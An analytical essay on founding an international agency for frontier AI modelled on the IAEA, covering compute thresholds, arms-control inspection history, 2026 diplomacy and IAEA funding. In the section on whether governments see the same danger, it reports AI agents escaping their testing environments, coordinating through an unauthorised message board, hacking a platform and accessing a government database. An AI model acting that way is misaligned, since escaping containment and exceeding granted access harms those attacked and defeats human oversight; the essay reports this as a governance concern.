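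Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it continues to cover only a few systems. The UN's advisers report that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade. At that rate, an agency would have to raise its threshold about fourfold a year to keep the number of systems steady. But to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, it would have to lower the threshold as that ability came to require less compute. One threshold cannot serve both aims, so the agency would probably have to concentrate on the newest and largest models and leave national governments to deal with abilities that no longer require much compute.

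Whatever its aim, the agency would have to revise the threshold often. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel guided by broad tests of what models can do, and note that the European Commission can already update the EU's threshold without full parliamentary approval. Governments may not give an international body the same freedom. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international security agreements for lessons about AI, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on controlling exports of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members decide by consensus, and Russia has used its position to impede updates to the lists of controlled items.

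Distributed training would weaken Belfield's reply in another way. A training run spread over many sites takes at least as many operations in total, but no single site has to be exceptionally large. The agency would then have to add up chip use across many owners, perhaps in several countries, and Brundage's distinction between the largest ten data centres and the largest thousand would matter a great deal. Chip records would still help, since somebody has to own the chips, but site visits would help less.

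The reply is weakest on what happens after training. A company might, for example, switch off a safety feature because it was slowing an effort to automate AI research. Brundage doubts that inspectors could easily track such a change, which requires no new data centre or large training run. The UN's advisers say an agency might verify how a model is used, but they expect the uses to become too numerous for human auditors to oversee them all.

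### How nuclear inspectors missed Iraq

Nuclear inspectors had physical material to measure from the beginning, but they took decades to look for it in the right places. The IAEA's Board approved the first safeguards arrangements in 1959, case by case, according to an IAEA legal guide (2013). Jennekens (2010) recalls in *IAEA Safeguards* that before 1970, safeguards mostly covered individual projects for which a state had received foreign material or equipment.

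The NPT came into force that year and required much broader safeguards. A committee of the Board negotiated a model agreement, which the IAEA issued as information circular 153 (INFCIRC/153). Under it, a state without nuclear weapons reports all its nuclear material and gives the agency information about its facilities. Inspectors routinely visit agreed points in those facilities, within limits on how often they come and how much they do. They can also request special inspections elsewhere if the state's information is inadequate. The aim is to detect the diversion of significant quantities of material in time, and to deter it through the risk of early detection.

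During the negotiations, one government proposed limiting inspections to the material a state reported. The committee rejected this, and the text gives the agency a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to *all* material in peaceful activities. For twenty years, however, the agency concentrated on declared material at declared sites. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* recounts how, after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Americans who had recently worked as inspectors said publicly that they could verify only what Iraq had declared. That was how the agency worked in practice, although the agreement did not limit it to declared material.

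Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful activities, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme. Annual inspections of Iraq's declared facilities had left the programme "virtually undetected", according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The agency had the legal authority to look beyond those facilities but no longer thought it did.

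The Board responded by reaffirming that inspectors must verify whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. The agency began to assess each state's nuclear programme as a whole instead of one facility at a time. In May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, under which a state gives inspectors more information and lets them routinely request access to more places. States choose whether to accept it. By December 2021, 152 had signed a protocol and 138 had put one into effect, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

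Belfield is encouraged that IAEA safeguards began small, but their biggest expansion came 27 years after the NPT took effect, following a war that exposed what inspectors had missed. An AI agency that started with declared data centres would be liable to miss undeclared ones too, and might not have 27 years to correct the problem. It would be wiser for the first agreement to include a right to look for undeclared sites, even if inspectors seldom used it.

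### When inspectors did find something

The IAEA's inspectors succeeded at detection in North Korea. In 1992 they found that the country's account of its nuclear material did not match their findings. In February 1993 the agency's Board called for access to two additional sites, and North Korea refused. On 1 April, about a year after inspections began, the Board found that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted, and reported the country to the UN Security Council. Other governments spent the next decade trying to bargain with North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

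The IAEA investigated a building in the Syrian desert only after Israel had destroyed it in September 2007. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very probably been an undeclared reactor. Its Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

Iran has a longer history of both problems. It began a secret nuclear programme in the late 1990s, which an exiled opposition group exposed in 2002. Inspectors followed up, and by November 2003 the Board had recorded that Iran had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in undeclared facilities. In 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered Iran to halt certain activities and imposed sanctions when it did not.

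This pressure helped produce the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA's reports confirmed Iran's initial compliance. Accurate inspection was not enough to keep the United States, Iran's most important partner in the agreement, from withdrawing in 2018 and restoring its sanctions. Iran gradually stopped keeping to the limits.

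In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it was not cooperating with the inquiry into uranium traces. On 12 June Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined in. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA later that month. It complained that the agency had failed to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites by November 2025. A second war began in February 2026 and damaged more facilities.

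On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against, eight members abstained, and one could not vote because it had not paid its dues. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged action by the Council unlikely, because Russia and China have vetoes and had condemned the resolution. The Council had acted on a similar report in 2006.

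Inspectors now know less about Iran's nuclear material than they did before the bombing. The agency calculated before the bombing that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short step from the 90% that weapons need. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, has warned that this could be enough for ten bombs. Nobody outside Iran has verified the stock since the bombing. Grossi told the Board in November 2026 that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*).

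Iran blames the attacks, and its ambassador says safe access to the bombed sites is materially impossible. Western governments reply that Grossi sees no technical obstacle. In its November report, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency accepted that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation" but said it could not rule out that declared material had been diverted.

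The agency had measured the stockpile closely and lost track of it when two governments bombed the sites and a third shut the inspectors out, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of detection. Brundage, who favours an IAEA for AI, observes that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the agency's main conclusions about it. Inspectors could measure enrichment far more easily than they could establish whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, a question on which American and Israeli officials apparently disagreed. An AI agency might likewise know how many chips a company had but be unable to determine what the company's government intended to do with them.

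An AI agency would also have less time to respond. The nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from being able to make a bomb, so that others would have time to act. Brundage thinks the equivalent interval for AI could be months or, for some important changes, hours, and that nobody yet knows which. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council 15 months after finding it in breach. In that time, the hypothetical data centre could complete about fifteen training runs above the threshold. An AI agency would need to be able to act within days on its own authority, for example by suspending access to computing time, before its board had agreed on further measures.

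### Chemical weapons, and inspection between rivals

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stronger inspection rights than the IAEA. Any of its 193 members can request a "challenge inspection" of another member with as little as 12 hours' notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council can stop the inspection.

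These rights did not solve the problem of enforcement. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, continued to use chemical weapons, and failed to comply with the OPCW's investigations. Inspectors still established what had happened, and the members suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021. But Russia's vetoes protected Syria in the Security Council, which had the power to impose serious penalties. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues described the matter as still largely unresolved.

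The United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia had lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, though not its membership, but the OPCW considered the evidence it had received "insufficiently substantiated" and opened no official inspection. In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024), Wasil concludes that international agreements cannot replace the support of the major powers, but he still sees value in them. Compliance tends to come and go, but an AI agreement that held for ten or twenty years could give researchers time to learn how to control advanced systems.

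The American and Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons are a more hopeful precedent for inspecting the leading AI powers. Under START I, each side inspected the other's sites at short notice. Inspectors also monitored certain facilities around the clock and examined every vehicle large enough to carry a controlled weapon. Both governments got equal access, and neither had to trust an international body. But this access depended on wider relations between the two countries. Russia halted inspections under the successor treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine.

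### Trade secrets and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention's ban took effect in 1975 with no means of verification, and governments later tried and failed to add inspections. The Soviet Union was a member, but it ran a secret programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox for use as weapons. Other countries learned the programme's full extent from two scientists who defected, in 1989 and 1992.

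In 1991 the members set up a group of experts to examine possible verification measures. The effort ended in 2001, when the United States rejected the proposed protocol. The American ambassador argued that a country could still conceal significant weapons work at sites it did not have to declare. Wasil and colleagues also report a concern that inspections would expose proprietary information. The two objections are hard to satisfy together, because inspectors who see more of a laboratory are more likely both to notice a weapons programme and to learn how a company makes its drugs.

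Frontier AI has a more serious version of the same problem, because the secrets include the model's weights as well as its training methods. If testers kept copies of several companies' models, the agency would become one of the world's most attractive targets for intelligence services. The UN's advisers warn that disclosing even the location or capacity of a data centre might give away strategic information.

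One proposed way to reduce the conflict is confidential computing, which recent chips support. A developer and a tester agree on a program and run it on the model and the test questions together. Each side sees the result but not what the other supplied. This can work now between parties that mainly worry about commercial rivals, but the UN's advisers doubt that it would withstand every attack by a state. Several governments would also have to examine the equipment for backdoors.

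Protecting employees who report violations would expose fewer secrets than ongoing inspections, and the UN's advisers list it as one of their four methods of verification. Past cases support including it: defectors revealed Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, and exiles exposed Iran's nuclear programme. But this protection depends on national law, and is likely to be weakest in the countries where outsiders most need employees' reports.

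The UN's advisers suggest running the most sensitive tests in neutral data centres that rival governments build and guard together. Testers could examine a model there without either side admitting foreigners to its own facilities. The governments would first have to agree on a site, the guards and whose chips to install.

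## Who would have to agree to found it

Any group of governments could sign a charter for an AI agency. But the agency would have little to inspect without the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, and it wouldn't cover America's main rival unless China joined. By late 2026, some twenty governments wanted to explore an international institution for frontier AI and China was calling for global governance, but the American government had refused several times.

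### The September Call

On 21 September 2026, two days before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked all UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

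This wording would let a government explore the idea for years without adopting it. Enabling verification might mean employing inspectors, or only giving states a place to exchange reports. The institution could call a meeting about a dangerous model, but the signatories do not propose that it could halt one. They also don't give it the job of promotion. They want every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, but they ask governments and regional organisations to arrange that. Their institution therefore resembles the safeguards half of Belfield's agency. It would probably have to offer more to win over most developing countries, which regard technology transfer as the IAEA's main job.

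None of the Security Council's five permanent members had signed when the Call appeared. Of the five countries that Belfield says control the chip supply chain, only the Netherlands had signed. *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, in Le Monde Informatique, reported France's absence, which was surprising because France had convened the Council's meeting. The United Arab Emirates signed, although Belfield had expected it to resent conditions on its chip imports. It is at least willing to discuss an institution that might set such conditions, though it has not accepted any by signing.

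### The United States, China and Russia

The Trump administration has opposed global governance of AI. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg rejected a global framework and urged free-market economies to work together instead (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). At the Security Council, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, New York University, 2026). President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026). He repeated his opposition to global rules at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

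Kratsios also said the United States wanted its allies and partners "to share in the benefits" of AI, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). Washington is offering to promote AI directly, without an agency or its safeguards. This weakens the case for an agency, because inspectors would have no access to American data centres and other countries could get some of the benefits without accepting inspection.

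American policy may change again. When Belfield wrote in 2024, an executive order required developers to report large training runs, and the United States was helping to found an international network of AI safety institutes. A later president could return to that approach, but the next one does not take office until January 2029.

China has been more welcoming. Its representative called for shared global governance at the Security Council, according to *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026). *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. In Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. China has also proposed an AI organisation of its own. But China risks little by supporting oversight in general terms while the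 United States is certain to refuse, and that support does not commit it to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. China had not signed the September Call at its launch.

Russia had not signed either. It has at most a small share of the world's AI computing power, so an agency could start work without it. But Russia could later veto any penalties the agency asked the Security Council to impose.

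### What Washington and Beijing agreed with each other

The two leading powers, the United States and China, have made one arrangement on AI. At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

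In November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. He told his audience to have "no illusions" about the countries' differences, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). The governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel between them or what should happen after a warning, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

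After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A market-news site also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), but this is weak evidence without a published text. The leaders did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

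The channel lets each government warn the other but gives neither the right to verify those warnings. It could still help a future agency because, to use it, officials will have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. That would be the first threshold for AI danger that the United States and China had set together.

### The companies

The heads of the two best-known American AI laboratories have asked for more than their government will accept. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what they told the Security Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control. His proposed system for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments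 would need something like an inspectorate.

Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring abilities and risks, quick reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing news of threats. Existing bodies could do most of this, so his requests were more modest than his 2023 comparison to the IAEA suggested. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models, wanted companies to be required to share full records of what their AI agents do. He also warned against fear-based accounts of AI and called for wider use of open-source tools. An agency that restricted the release of model weights would probably lose his support.

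These speeches matter because the companies own much of what an agency would inspect, and inspection would be far easier if they were willing. But the companies have a commercial reason to want common rules, because the rules would bind their competitors too. An American company would find it hard to admit an international agency's inspectors against its government's wishes, so the companies cannot make up for the US government's refusal.

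### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a text in Paris. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) and the Dutch government as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had also signed the September Call. Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone were new signatories, adding two permanent members of the Security Council and a second chip-supplying country. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

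The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, backed by shared technical standards, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers committed to keeping mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, one of the cheaper ways to uncover violations.

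The Paris text, however, is weaker than the September Call on an agency. Its signatories would only explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and they leave oversight of safety standards to national authorities. This is closer to O'Keefe's plan, in which members regulate their own companies, than to Belfield's. The softer wording may have been necessary to get Britain, France, Japan and several American companies to sign.

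The Paris Call sets no deadlines or penalties, and assigns nobody to check whether the signatories keep their promises. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it has no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The signatories also cover little of the supply chain. Belfield thought a chip registry could start with reports from six companies, but of those six, only Microsoft signed.

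Britain will try next. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a single set of global standards. The G20 is a better forum for this than Paris because the United States and China both belong to it, but it works by consensus, so either country can block an agreement.

### Whether governments see the same danger

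Belfield expected tests of new models to answer critics who say that governments agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. By late 2026, governments also had incidents to consider. In July, a group of OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. The UN's scientific panel on AI described the episode in a brief. The Center on International Cooperation reported that Australia's prime minister disclosed another case on the day of the Security Council meeting, in which an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

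AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate in September, compared with five mentions four years earlier, but this doesn't mean governments agree about it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Security Council about three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. A government that worries mainly about concentration of power may want wider access to frontier models, while one that worries about misuse may want narrower access.

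The American government acknowledges some of the danger. Bessent speaks of shared risks, and his government has agreed to exchange warnings with China. But Kratsios argued that worry about controlling AI was no reason to pause it or to constrain it with a new global structure. The disagreement with Washington is now more about who should have authority to prevent serious harm from AI than about whether AI can cause it. More incidents might not settle that disagreement, because the Trump administration could respond by strengthening its own controls.

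The critics also overstate how much governments agreed in the 1950s. Those governments argued at length over safeguards and could not define "military purpose". US support is a more important difference between then and now. In 1953 the United States, then the leading nuclear power, proposed the agency and was prepared to supply nuclear material for it. It is now the leading AI power and the main opponent of a new agency.

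### Four ways to found an agency

Governments could create an agency by treaty, by UN General Assembly resolution, by building on the network of AI safety institutes, or as a club of allies, but the quicker routes produce weaker bodies.

| Route | Who must consent | How long a precedent took | Likely powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty | Each state that it would bind | IAEA: 43 months from proposal to founding | Legal right to inspect members |
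| General Assembly resolution | A majority of UN members, or two-thirds on important questions | UN AI panel: about 17 months from agreement in principle to appointing members | Research, debate and recommendations |
| Network of institutes | Participating governments, and companies for access to models | Six months from agreement to first meeting | Shared tests and methods |
| Club of allies | The club's members, including the chip exporters if chips are the incentive | Financial Action Task Force: nine months to its first standards | Common rules, and trade limits on outsiders |

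A treaty is the only one of these routes that reliably gives inspectors a legal right of entry, but it is also the hardest. Each government must sign and then usually get approval at home, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has strong inspection rights, took more than a decade to negotiate and another four years to come into force, in 1997. Negotiations can also fail after years of effort, as they did over inspections for biological weapons.

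No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so a majority can create a body over American objections. In September 2024, UN members agreed in principle to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups. The Assembly adopted detailed terms in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against, the Associated Press reported. But the Panel assesses evidence without prescribing policy, and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion. The Assembly could set up an AI promotion office in the same way, or convene a conference to negotiate a treaty, but it could not oblige a state to open a data centre to inspectors.

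The Security Council can impose binding duties on every UN member. France argued that AI belongs on the Council's agenda because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to get. But for now, the American veto rules out founding the agency through the Council.

Building on the institutes' network requires the least diplomacy, because the participating governments have already agreed to cooperate. Their experts can agree on how to test for a dangerous ability and leave each government to decide whether its companies must pass the test. The network would need a new legal basis before it could inspect anyone.

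A club of allies could go further and put pressure on countries outside it by restricting their access to chips. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the models for the AI organisation that Robert Trager and colleagues propose, already puts pressure on outsiders without a treaty. The leading industrial economies created it in 1989 as a small group to fight money laundering. It publicly lists countries with weak controls, which makes banks wary of them.

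In 2026, support for such a club was split between two groups. The American-led group, Pax Silica, deals with the AI supply chain. At its June summit, Helberg introduced a declaration urging governments to approach AI mainly "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction. The countries that signed the September Call or the Paris declaration want common safety rules, but most have few chips to offer or withhold. A club with the powers Belfield wants would need both the American-led group's chips and the other governments' interest in safeguards.

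In *Global AI governance* (2024), Huw Roberts and colleagues identified three barriers to substantive cooperation: AI's central place in the rivalry between states, badly functioning international institutions, and disagreement about which problems should come first. They recommended strengthening and coordinating existing institutions instead of creating an ambitious new one. Events since then have reduced disagreement about whether frontier AI is dangerous but have done little to reduce the rivalry.

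### How far Belfield's plan has got

Belfield expected an agency to grow in five phases, each making the next easier. He thought that once governments had common structures, they would want to close loopholes and stop others from free-riding. After two years, only the phases that involve testing and sharing methods have made real progress.

1. *Run the first frontier evaluations.* This has happened. The American and British institutes tested GPT-5 in 2025, and by November 2026 Washington was preparing to compare testing methods with Beijing. The September signatories were still calling for testing to become mandatory.
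2. *Develop the network of institutes.* Ten countries and the EU agreed to form it in May 2024, and it first met that November. It survives as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its name no longer includes "safety", a word that the American and British institutes also dropped from their own names in 2025. The Paris signatories want it to help make test results comparable across countries, which is useful but narrower than the sharing of confidential information that Belfield envisaged.
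3. *Agree on safeguards at the AI summits.* This is well behind schedule. Governments meeting in Seoul in 2024 hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready for the French summit of February 2025. The United States and Britain refused to sign that summit's declaration. In November 2026, the Paris signatories were still promising to establish a common framework.
4. *Monitor compliance.* Outsiders can informally check whether companies have published what they promised, but the Paris signatories gave no international body the job.
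5. *Try out audits and inspections of data centres.* No international agency has begun these.

Progress slows where the plan starts to require obligations. Governments could test models and compare methods without giving up any authority, so success in the early phases was never strong evidence that they would accept the later ones. Belfield expected cooperation to produce pressure for more cooperation. That may still happen, but so far most of the new pressure has come from incidents that governments did not plan for.

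### Starting without China

Belfield would prefer every major AI developer to be in one forum, because none could then gain an advantage by cutting corners on safety. But he expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China. The United States and China might be too hostile to work together, China objects to the American-led chip controls, and the United States and its allies fear Chinese espionage. An allied agency could also use those chip controls to encourage countries to join, since the controls already exclude China.

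Espionage is the best reason to leave China out. Inspectors might learn about a company's security or training methods, and an agency that included China would probably employ some Chinese staff. Vetting could reduce this risk, and the IAEA already lets states object to particular inspectors. But an AI company has more to lose from one information leak than a power station does, because a thief can copy a whole model.

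Starting without China would conflict with Belfield's own concern that democratic countries should not be held back by rules that others ignore. American companies would accept inspection while their main foreign rivals accepted none. Under the participation condition, a frontier state's main reason to join is the assurance that its rivals are complying. China is the main rival of the United States, so leaving it out would remove much of the benefit that might persuade the United States to join.

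China could also recruit countries that dislike the allied agency's terms by offering them chips and open-weight models without inspection. If the agency had grown out of export controls aimed at China, many governments might see it as a way to protect American dominance, as some believe the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. The IAEA avoided part of this problem because both superpowers were founding members, though it did not require either to accept inspection.

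Belfield's plan also assumed that the United States would lead. In 2026, the governments most interested in an institution would have to start without either leading power. They could still write standards, test the models sold in their countries and train experts in other countries. They might have some leverage, because the Netherlands and Japan are important suppliers to the chip industry. But using it against American companies would risk a serious quarrel with an ally.

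The two leading powers may therefore have to agree to inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under START I. Each could inspect the other's largest data centres while a wider agency dealt with standards and other countries. Their new dialogue is far from such an agreement, but it already includes the two governments whose consent matters most.

### Nuclear time and AI time

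The IAEA came into being 43 months after Eisenhower's speech. Its model agreement for broad inspections followed about thirteen years later, by Belfield's count. If an AI agency followed the same timetable, starting from the September Call, it would open in April 2030 and get broad inspection rights in about 2043.

If training compute keeps doubling about every six months, the largest training run will grow about 140-fold before the agency opens. Belfield expects a new generation of frontier models every one to two years, so two to four generations would appear before the agency opens and another six to thirteen before broad inspections begin. Nobody can draft inspection rules now for models that far ahead. Belfield wrote in 2024 that policymakers did not have to commit to his agency "any time soon". That advice was reasonable for an institution meant to grow slowly, but it is hard to reconcile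 with the incidents of 2026 if the agency is supposed to deal with the kind of systems involved in them.

An AI agency would not necessarily take as long as the IAEA did. The IAEA was delayed partly because it lacked material to safeguard, whereas an AI agency would have large data centres to inspect from the start. Its founders could also write broad inspection rights into the first treaty and let experts update the technical thresholds. This would save years after the founding but might delay the founding itself, because governments would have to settle inspection rights, the most contentious question, first.

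They could also begin some of the work before a treaty takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, is still not in force because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its preparatory commission has still built a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions, and it shares the data with member states. On-site inspections cannot start until the treaty is in force. A preparatory body for AI could similarly collect declarations and compare them with chip records during the negotiations. Unlike the test-ban commission, which can detect an explosion without the cooperation of the country that set it off, the AI body would need access to chip records, most of which belong to companies in countries that have not agreed to share them.

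## Who would pay, and what the money does to the mandate

An agency that both promotes and safeguards AI has to divide its money between the two jobs, and its members will disagree about the split. The IAEA's members have argued about this for decades, and its budget is a useful guide to the disputes an AI agency would face.

### The IAEA's two kinds of money

Assessed contributions are dues that every member owes under a fixed scale. Voluntary contributions are whatever a government or other donor chooses to give. Dues pay for nearly all of the IAEA's regular budget, which is €442.1 million for 2026, including €6 million for major investments, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). The table shows, in millions of euros, how the agency planned to spend the rest, along with the other money it expected or hoped to receive for its operations.

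| Work | Regular budget | Unfunded, sought from donors | Technical cooperation programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (safeguards) | 171.4 | 40.2 | 0 |
| Nuclear power and science | 47.7 | 22.9 | 19.3 |
| Health, food, water and environment | 48.5 | 23.8 | 75.0 |
| Safety and security | 42.8 | 61.3 | 34.1 |
| Managing technical cooperation | 31.1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Policy and administration | 94.6 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
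| Total | 436.1 | 159.4 | 129.1 |

Safeguards take 39% of the regular operating budget, far more than the roughly €127 million for power, science, health, food and the management of technical cooperation. But the technical cooperation programme contributes another €94 million to those promotional fields, which puts promotion ahead of safeguards, at about €222 million.

Most of the programme's money comes from the Technical Cooperation Fund, which is legally voluntary but works partly like dues. Members agree on a target for the fund, €98 million for 2027, and expect each government to pay its share. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has urged members to pay these shares "in full and on time", along with their dues.

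Other voluntary money gives the donor more control. A government can choose the project, the country and the period, and can decline to renew its gift. Nuclear security gets €7.3 million from the regular budget and needs another €43 million from donors, so about 85% of the planned work depends on such gifts. Donors can also steer technical cooperation, because the Board approves more projects than the fund can afford and the rest wait for a sponsor. The *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), by the developing countries' bloc, puts these unfunded projects at about €59 million in 2025, nearly 60% of the fund's budget.

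Another *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) reports that voluntary contributions made up 34.7% of the IAEA's €708.2 million revenue in 2025, and that these contributions had fallen by 5.1% in a year. It warns that relying too much on such money could harm the agency's independence. The IAEA nevertheless plans to look for more private and "non-traditional" donors. For an AI agency, the obvious non-traditional donors would be the companies it would inspect.

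### How members bargain over the two budgets

Governments that mainly want help and governments that mainly want inspection both complain that their own priority depends too much on voluntary money. At the IAEA's budget committee in May 2026, the EU (2026) argued that safeguards are a legal obligation and will probably need more funding because the amount of nuclear material under safeguards keeps growing. It added that nuclear security relies too heavily on donors. The G77 wanted "sufficient, assured and predictable" money for technical cooperation, and a regular budget that treats promotion, safety and safeguards as equally important.

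The bloc also wants the target for the Technical Cooperation Fund to rise at the same rate as the regular budget, so spending more on inspection would raise that target too. If members raised spending on verification by 10%, or €17.1 million, the regular operating budget would grow by 3.9%. The same percentage increase would add about €3.8 million to the target for the €98 million fund, or about 22 cents for each extra euro spent on verification.

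Recently, neither side has had much to offer the other. The IAEA proposed a budget that kept up with inflation, but members agreed to hold it flat in cash terms for 2026 and 2027, which cut €51 million from the plan over the two years. The EU warned that repeated real cuts would eventually damage the agency's work, then accepted the 2027 figure "in the spirit of consensus". The G77 considered both the regular budget and the fund too small. Inspectors therefore have more material to check with less purchasing power, and the promotional work is also short of money.

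How members share the bill reflects the same bargain. The *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (IAEA, 2025) splits the 2026 dues into €172.4 million for safeguards and €266.6 million for everything else. Many poorer states have long received a discount on the safeguards part, called shielding, and 32 states pay extra to cover it. The agency began phasing out the discount in 2006, and the last group of shielded states now pays 88% of its normal share. An AI agency might need a similar discount, because the countries it would inspect least have little reason to pay for inspecting data centres elsewhere. But the discount also makes the states that pay extra more likely to feel that the inspectorate belongs to them.

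### When members pay late

In June 2026 the EU expressed alarm at the Director General's warning that the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August (*Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). More than half of the agency's members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid that year's dues. The EU had already backed a larger cash reserve equal to one-twelfth of the regular budget, which would be about €37 million, or one month's spending.

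The UN was in similar trouble. Its finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, warned in July that it had no cash beyond August, as The Hitavada reported in *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). China still owed about $430 million for the year, and the United States owed about $2 billion from earlier years. The General Assembly had just changed a rule that required the UN to return unspent funds to its members even when they had never paid the money in, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026).

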